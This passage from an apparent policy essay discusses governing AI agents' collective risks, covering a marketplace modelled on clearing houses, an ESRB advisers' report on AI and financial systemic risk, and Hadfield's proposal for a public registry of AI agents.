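| Agent registry | Who is responsible, but not what agents do together | Can set conditions for registration | Could require insurance | Only if others check the register |

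The marketplace comes closest. In the example of the 1,000 pharmacies whose agents double their orders, a single wholesaler can limit each pharmacy to its usual amount, so a marketplace would add little. But if there are six wholesalers, an agent could place its usual order with each, and none would notice. A marketplace that handled all the orders could see the total and limit it. It could also discourage hoarding by taking a deposit on any extra order and returning it once the pharmacy had dispensed the medicine, although a pharmacy facing a real outbreak would also have to find the money for the deposit.

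The marketplace would lose this advantage if the agents could bypass it by emailing the wholesalers. Clearing houses became important partly because governments required firms to use them for certain trades. A similar requirement for AI agents would also give the marketplace captive customers, so it would be justified only where the possible harm is serious.

This kind of hub is unsuited to some harms. A clearing house can offset debts against each other and sell a failed member's contracts, but nobody can offset a wrongly rejected job application against a wrongly accepted one. A clearing house also would not have prevented the bond sell-off. It could have ensured that sellers got their money, but the price would still have collapsed, and its margin calls might have forced more firms to sell.

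### Advice to the European Systemic Risk Board

The European Systemic Risk Board monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, December 2025), a report from the board's scientific advisers, ranks the features of AI that could make those risks worse. The difficulty of monitoring AI comes first, followed by concentration among providers and the use of similar models.

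The advisers think existing tools are probably sufficient if regulators adjust them. Banks might need more capital to cover cyberattacks, and more cash in case depositors withdraw money faster. Trading halts might need to cover more markets and take effect more often, perhaps with AI deciding when. Funds and insurers could label products that rely on AI. Supervisors would need more staff and, ideally, their own AI systems, so they do not depend on the companies they oversee.

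Nearly all of these measures apply to financial firms. Cecchetti and colleagues note that the EU's authorities for system-wide financial risk cannot regulate AI providers, which are not financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU. To reach the providers, they mainly propose giving them "skin in the game", much as lenders require collateral from mortgage borrowers. This could supply the missing funds for losses. But if providers insured themselves against those losses, the risk might build up at a few insurers, as it did at AIG, and they want authorities to watch for that.

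The advice is sensible for banks, which supervisors already know well. It is less convincing on shared models, because a larger capital requirement makes a bank safer without revealing how many others use the same model. The advisers acknowledge that concentration and similar models may require fundamental changes to the current rules. They base their general confidence in existing tools on developments up to autumn 2025, and warn that later changes in AI could require an entirely new approach.

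### Registering AI agents

Suppose an AI agent agrees to sell a shop 500 laptops, takes the payment and never delivers. The shop can sue only if it can find out who is responsible for the agent. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes that the law require agents to have a lasting public identity tied to a person or company that a court can reach. Similarly, companies must already register an address where anyone can deliver legal papers.

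Under this proposal, businesses that deal with an agent would have to check its registration, as employers must check that a new worker has the right to work. If the authorities cancelled the registration, lawful businesses would stop dealing with the agent, and it would quickly lose most of its economic value. The registry could therefore halt an agent without controlling the computers it runs on. A fraudster's agent could still deal with anyone who did not check.

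Hadfield also thinks the law may eventually let agents own property, make contracts and be sued in their own name. They would then need assets or insurance to pay claims. Otherwise, a company could deploy an agent with no money, and anyone the agent harmed would have nobody to sue who could pay.

Private companies have started to build parts of such a system. In 2025 Visa introduced a way for online shops to recognise approved shopping agents, and Google published a payment protocol that records what a user has authorised an agent to buy. These systems can help settle disputes over purchases. But as Hadfield notes of private registers in general, they can govern only their own members, so protecting outsiders would require a public register.

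Registration mainly gives regulators someone to hold responsible, which is not enough when every agent has behaved reasonably. The 1,000 pharmacies could all register their ordering agents properly and still cause a shortage. The register would be more useful if it also recorded which model each agent runs on and what the agent does. A regulator could then see that, say, 700 of the 1,000 agents use the same model, and test how they respond to a shortage before one occurs.

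Cancelling all 700 registrations at once would leave most of the pharmacies unable to order automatically. The regulator would need a milder option, such as limiting the agents to their usual orders while the provider corrects the model. The registry would also become a hub. If businesses had to check it before every transaction, an outage could stop every registered agent, so the registry would need a backup and a rule for what agents may do while it is down.
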